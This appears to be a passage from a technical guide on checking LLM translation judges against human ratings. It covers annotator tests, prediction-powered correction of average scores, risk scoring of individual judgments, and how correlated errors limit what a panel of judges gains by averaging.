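The formula from the previous section gives a rough idea of how much the judges have in common. If the linguists' mistakes are independent, each linguist's correlation with true quality is √0.71, or 0.84. Each judge's correlation with true quality is then 0.65/0.84, or 0.77. Two judges with independent mistakes would correlate at 0.77 × 0.77, or about 0.6, well below the actual 0.83. The judges' scores must therefore reflect something that the linguists' scores don't. It could be a shared mistake, or a real difference in meaning that the linguists missed.

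The 0.78 also looks better than it should beside the linguists' 0.71, because averages correlate more highly than single raters do. If the judges had been three more linguists of the same standard, the two averages should have correlated at about

3 × 0.71 / (1 + 2 × 0.71) = 0.88

The panel is good enough to compare models whose average scores are far apart, but it isn't equivalent to three linguists.

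#### What a round trip can't show

A bad translation can become perfect English when it is translated back. If a model translates "It's raining cats and dogs" into German word for word, a German reader may be puzzled, but the same model can translate it word for word back into English and get a 5. Back-translation can also hide clumsy grammar and the wrong level of formality. It would probably hide the use of Modern Standard Arabic instead of Egyptian Arabic too, an error that judges in the Apple study failed to penalize.

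A good translation can also get a low score if the model translates it back badly, and the score doesn't show which step went wrong. Burkert and colleagues acknowledge these problems and cite earlier research in which round-trip quality correlated with the quality of the one-way translation. Their human check covers only the comparison of the two English texts. Checking the translation itself would require raters who can read the other language.

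## Checking a judge against a sample of human ratings

Researchers call a judge "reliable" for three different reasons. It may give the same scores when it gets the same prompt again. Its scores may survive harmless changes to the prompt, such as a new aspect order. Or they may agree with people's scores. A judge can have the first two properties without the third. Suppose a judge that should score overall quality reacts only to how fluent the English is:

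| Translation of *Der Hund ist rausgerannt* | Human | Judge, first run | Judge, second run | Judge, aspects reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The dog ran outside | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| The dog stayed inside | 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| The dog is outside run | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The judge's scores never change, yet their correlation with the human scores is exactly 0.

A judge can be repeatable but still biased by position, as Qwen 3 8B was. Small changes to the prompt's wording can also affect accuracy. *TQLite* (2026) edited the GEMBA-MQM prompt only to remove ambiguities, and accuracy on WMT 2022 data fell slightly.

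Poor repeatability limits how closely a judge can agree with human ratings. If the variation between runs is random and two runs correlate at r, the expected correlation between a single run and human ratings is at most √r. For r = 0.64, the limit is 0.80. Running the judge twice is cheap, so it makes sense to do so before paying for human ratings.

### Drawing and rating the sample

The developer should draw the sample at random from the texts the judge will score, in the language pair where they plan to use it. They should fix the model version, prompt and score range before checking the judge. A developer who uses the ratings to choose among several prompts needs a second set of ratings to test the chosen prompt, because chance probably raised its agreement with the first set a little.

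At least two people should rate every item independently. With only one rating per item, a correlation of 0.5 could mean that the judge is poor or that it is as good as a person.

In *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (Metzger, 2026), three models translated 15,493 passages of Buddhist scripture from Pali into English, and a panel of stronger models scored the translations with a reference-free GEMBA prompt. On 3,000 translations that models had labelled with the help of a published translation, reviewing the riskiest 10% would have caught 81.6% of the major errors. That figure could partly reflect models agreeing with each other, so Metzger personally labelled 500 items, and the GEMBA scores were still the best of five reference-free signals. This check is useful, but one human rater isn't enough to show how the judges compare with a person.

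With two raters, the developer can compare the judge's agreement with each rater to the raters' agreement with each other. If the raters correlate at 0.55 and the judge correlates with them at 0.50 and 0.46, the judge is 0.07 behind on average. To estimate the uncertainty in that gap, a program randomly draws passages from the sample, with replacement, to make a new sample of the same size, then recalculates all three correlations and the gap. It repeats this a thousand times or more and takes the middle 95% of the gaps as the interval. If the interval runs from 0.19 behind to 0.05 ahead, the judge may be clearly worse than a person or slightly better, and the developer needs more ratings.

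The standard formula for a correlation of 0.6 shows how slowly the uncertainty shrinks:

| Passages rated | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 30 | 0.31 to 0.79 |
| 100 | 0.46 to 0.71 |
| 400 | 0.53 to 0.66 |

Thirty passages are enough to reveal severe disagreement between the judge and the human raters, but not much else. A hundred is a reasonable minimum. Several translations of the same passage count as one passage, because a hard source tends to make all of them worse. The program should therefore sample by passage and include all of each passage's translations.

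### The alternative annotator test

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turn this comparison into a yes-or-no decision. Their test needs at least three raters and usually 50 to 100 items:

1. Leave out one rater. For each item, measure how far the judge's score is from the remaining raters' scores, and how far the left-out rater's score is from them.
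2. Calculate the share of items on which the judge is at least as close as the left-out rater, and the share on which the rater is at least as close as the judge. Ties count toward both shares.
3. Test whether the judge's share is significantly higher than the rater's share minus an allowance, ε, for the judge being cheaper. Calderon and colleagues set ε at 0.2 for expert raters, 0.15 for skilled ones and 0.1 for crowd workers.
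4. Repeat this for every rater, and correct for having run several tests.
5. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of the raters.

For numerical scores, the distance in step 1 is the square root of the average squared difference. Suppose three people give "The dog walked outside" 80, 70 and 60, and the judge gives it 72. If we leave out the first person, the judge's distance from the other two is √((2² + 12²)/2) = 8.6 and the first person's is √((10² + 20²)/2) = 15.8, so the judge is closer. If we leave out the second person instead, the judge's distance from the other two is 10.2 and the second person's is 10.0, so the person is closer.

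Suppose that over 100 items the judge is closer on 45, the left-out rater is closer on 38, and they tie on 17. Counting ties for both, the shares are 0.62 and 0.55. With ε = 0.2, the judge is 0.27 above the threshold, or about three standard errors, and wins easily. With ε = 0.1, it is only 1.9 standard errors above. If all three raters produced that result, the judge would fail once the program corrected for three tests. Because ε can decide the outcome, a developer should choose it before seeing the results. With a large enough sample, ε also allows a judge slightly worse than the raters to pass.

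Calderon and colleagues applied the test to news summaries that three experts had rated. None of the six models passed with a plain prompt. With four worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4o mini beat 77% of the experts on average and Gemini 1.5 Pro beat 59%. Most models passed on coherence and relevance but failed on consistency and fluency, so a judge that scores several aspects needs a separate test for each.

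The summaries also showed a weakness in measuring closeness. Mistral 7B's scores had a correlation of only 0.12 with the human scores, yet on 62% of items they were at least as close to the other experts' scores as the left-out expert's were, the best result of the six. GPT-4o had the highest correlation, 0.54, but its figure for closeness was only 48%. Calderon and colleagues partly attribute this to unbalanced scores. If people give most texts a 5, a judge that gives nearly everything a 5 will usually be close without telling good texts from bad, so a developer should also check a ranking statistic.

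#### When the raters disagree

If the remaining raters disagree with each other, chance largely determines whether the judge or the left-out rater is closer to them. The test then rarely finds a significant win, so even a good judge is likely to fail. Calderon and colleagues see some value in this, since a failure can be a sign of unclear guidelines or unsuitable raters. But the result alone doesn't show whether the judge or the ratings are at fault, which is a problem for translation, where human agreement is often low.

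Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, propose a successor that doesn't need the same people to rate every item. For each item, a program draws three human ratings, replaces one with the judge's, and checks how much Krippendorff's alpha falls over the whole sample. The judge passes if the fall is reliably smaller than

0.1 × (1 − human alpha)

This test has the opposite weakness, because the permitted fall grows as people disagree more. A judge that scores at random takes part in two of the three pairs of raters, so it leaves roughly a third of the original alpha:

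| Human alpha | With a random judge | Fall | Permitted fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.04 |
| 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.095 |

The random judge passes in the second row. In simulations by Omar and colleagues, random judges began to pass when human alpha was below 0.1, and they recommend using the test only when alpha is 0.2 or above.

Above that level, the test seems to work well. With 100 simulated items, it passed 88% of judges that were more accurate than the raters and fewer than 5% of those that were less accurate. On a set of photos with known labels, eight of the nine judge setups that were at least as accurate as people passed, and none of the 36 others did. Across 20 datasets, judges prompted to reason first passed in 71 of 201 cases. None of the datasets was about translation, and the results varied too much by task to predict how a translation judge would do.

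### Correcting the judge's average

A judge that fails such a test can still save human work if the developer needs only an average, such as the mean score of a translation system. *Prediction-powered estimation* takes the judge's average over all the translations and corrects it with a small rated sample:

estimate = average judge score + average (human − judge) on the rated sample

Suppose the judge gives 10,000 translations an average of 86. People rate another 200 and score them 5 points lower than the judge does, on average. The estimate is 86 − 5 = 81. (Including the 200 in the judge's average would hardly change it.) The standard error is

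√( s²_J / N + s²_D / n )

where N and n are the numbers of unrated and rated translations, s_J is the standard deviation of the judge's scores, and s_D is that of the differences between human and judge. If human and judge scores both have a standard deviation of 20 and correlate at 0.8, then s²_D = 400 + 400 − 2 × 0.8 × 400 = 160. The standard error is √(400/10,000 + 160/200) = 0.92. The 200 human ratings alone would give 20/√200 = 1.41, and people would have to rate about 476 translations to reach 0.92 without the judge.

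With a poor judge, the correction adds more noise than it removes. The usual solution is to multiply every judge score in the formula by a weight, λ. At λ = 1 this is the plain correction, and at λ = 0 it ignores the judge. The best weight depends mostly on how well the judge's scores correlate with the human ones:

| Correlation | Standard error, λ = 1 | Standard error, best λ | Human ratings saved, best λ |
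|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.92 | 0.86 | 63% |
| 0.5 | 1.43 | 1.23 | 25% |
| 0.3 | 1.69 | 1.35 | 9% |
| 0 | 2.01 | 1.41 | 0% |

At a correlation of 0.5, the plain correction is already slightly worse than the 1.41 from human ratings alone. With the best weight, the judge can't make the estimate worse, at least if the sample is large enough to estimate the weight well, but a judge whose scores don't correlate with human ratings saves nothing. When there are many more unrated translations than rated ones, the share of human ratings saved is close to the square of the correlation.

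The rated sample has to be random for this to work. If people rate only the translations that the judge scored low, their average difference from the judge won't apply to the rest. The method corrects only the average score and doesn't make individual scores more accurate.

#### How much real metrics save

Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, applied this method to comparing two translation systems. The correlation that matters there is between two differences on the same passage: how much better people think system A's translation is than system B's, and how much better the metric rates it. They squared this correlation and averaged it over all pairs of systems in six WMT datasets. The table gives the share of human ratings saved:

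| Dataset | Best metric | Its saving | GEMBA | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–German, 2022 | MetricX | 15.5% | – | 1.3% |
| English–Russian, 2022 | MetricX | 13.5% | – | 1.4% |
| Chinese–English, 2022 | COMET-22 | 9.3% | – | 0.5% |
| English–Chinese, 2023 | COMET-Kiwi | 18.6% | 9.0% | 0.3% |
| Japanese–English, 2023 | COMET-Kiwi | 10.1% | 6.2% | 1.6% |
| Czech–Ukrainian, 2024 | MetricX | 12.4% | 6.9% | 4.3% |

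GEMBA, the only prompted judge in the table, saved less than the best trained metrics. On Japanese–English it came third of 35 metrics at ranking whole systems but only 16th in savings, which depend on detecting differences within single passages. These GEMBA versions ran on GPT-4, and newer judges may save more.

All the savings are small, and the human ratings are probably part of the reason. If two people's score differences correlate at 0.3, then by the formula in the section on human agreement, even a perfect judge's would correlate with one person's at √0.3, so the judge would save only 30%. Better raters would therefore make a judge more useful.

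Correcting the judge's scores with human ratings is much more reliable than using the judge alone, even when the saving is small. When Gao and colleagues calculated 95% intervals from GEMBA's scores alone, the intervals were very narrow and contained the true difference only about 30% of the time. The intervals corrected with human ratings contained it close to 95% of the time.

They also warn about small samples. With 20 rated passages, the usual significance test found a nonexistent difference in up to 12.3% of simulated trials, instead of the intended 5%. A *permutation test*, which compares the result with those obtained by randomly reversing the sign of each passage's score differences, stayed near 5%. Having people rate the same passages for both systems was more efficient in nearly every case than using different passages for each.

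### Which single judgments to trust

An average can be sound while many of the judgments behind it are wrong, so a publisher may want to know which ones to check. Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, try to predict when a panel of judges will pick the wrong one of two answers by majority vote. Their method, SCUR, gives each decision a risk score without using any correct answers. It combines three warning signs:

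- The panel's overall preference is close to 50–50.
- Individual judges are unsure, or their confidence doesn't fit what the other judges' answers predict.
- The preference shifts when the prompt changes.

For the third sign, Ba and colleagues ran five judges under six conditions, combining two answer orders with three sets of instructions: standard, strict, and one that asks for evidence first. They did this on only two of their five benchmarks. On a third they varied only the answer order, and on the largest two they didn't vary the prompt.

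Each method was tested on how often it gave a wrong decision a higher risk score than a right one, where guessing would give 0.5. SCUR averaged 0.702, against 0.673 for the best simpler method, which uses only how close the panel's average probability is to 50–50. The panels were wrong on about 27% of items overall, compared with 14.7% of the half that SCUR rated safest and 17.4% of the half that the simpler method rated safest.

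This gain is modest and provides little evidence about the value of the six conditions. The two benchmarks that used them had only 83 and 40 test items, and SCUR scored just 0.654 and 0.632 there. None of the data involved translation. Still, SCUR beat the simpler methods even on items where at least 80% of the judges agreed, and errors on those items are the hardest to notice. In one example, all 17 judges chose the same wrong answer, and only their sensitivity to the prompt revealed the error.

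### What averaging can remove

Suppose a judge's score for a passage has a random error with a standard deviation of 3 points, which changes from call to call, and a fixed error with a standard deviation of 6, because the model misreads that passage the same way every time. One call has a total error of √(9 + 36) = 6.7. Averaging ten calls reduces it to √(0.9 + 36) = 6.1, and more calls cannot bring it below 6. Rotating the aspect and option orders between calls also averages out errors caused by order, but not a misreading that occurs in every order.

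Using different models can cancel some of the fixed error, as far as the models misread different passages. If k judges are equally good and their errors correlate at r, the panel is worth

k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

independent judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.391 among nine judges, which makes them worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18. Adding more judges of the same kind would never take the total past 1/0.391, or about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, where independent errors would have produced less than one such item in the whole set. About half of those unanimous mistakes came from wrongly labelling something a contradiction, and no way of combining the votes could have corrected them.

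*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found a smaller overlap among ten open models, which were equivalent to 3.51 independent judges. Errors correlated less between different models (0.24 on average) than between two judges that differed only in the random seed used in training (0.36 to 0.39).

Shared errors also affect significance tests. If ten judges each vote on 100 pairs of translations, a program that treats the 1,000 votes as independent will report a confidence interval that is far too narrow. It should first combine the ten votes on each pair and count 100 observations.
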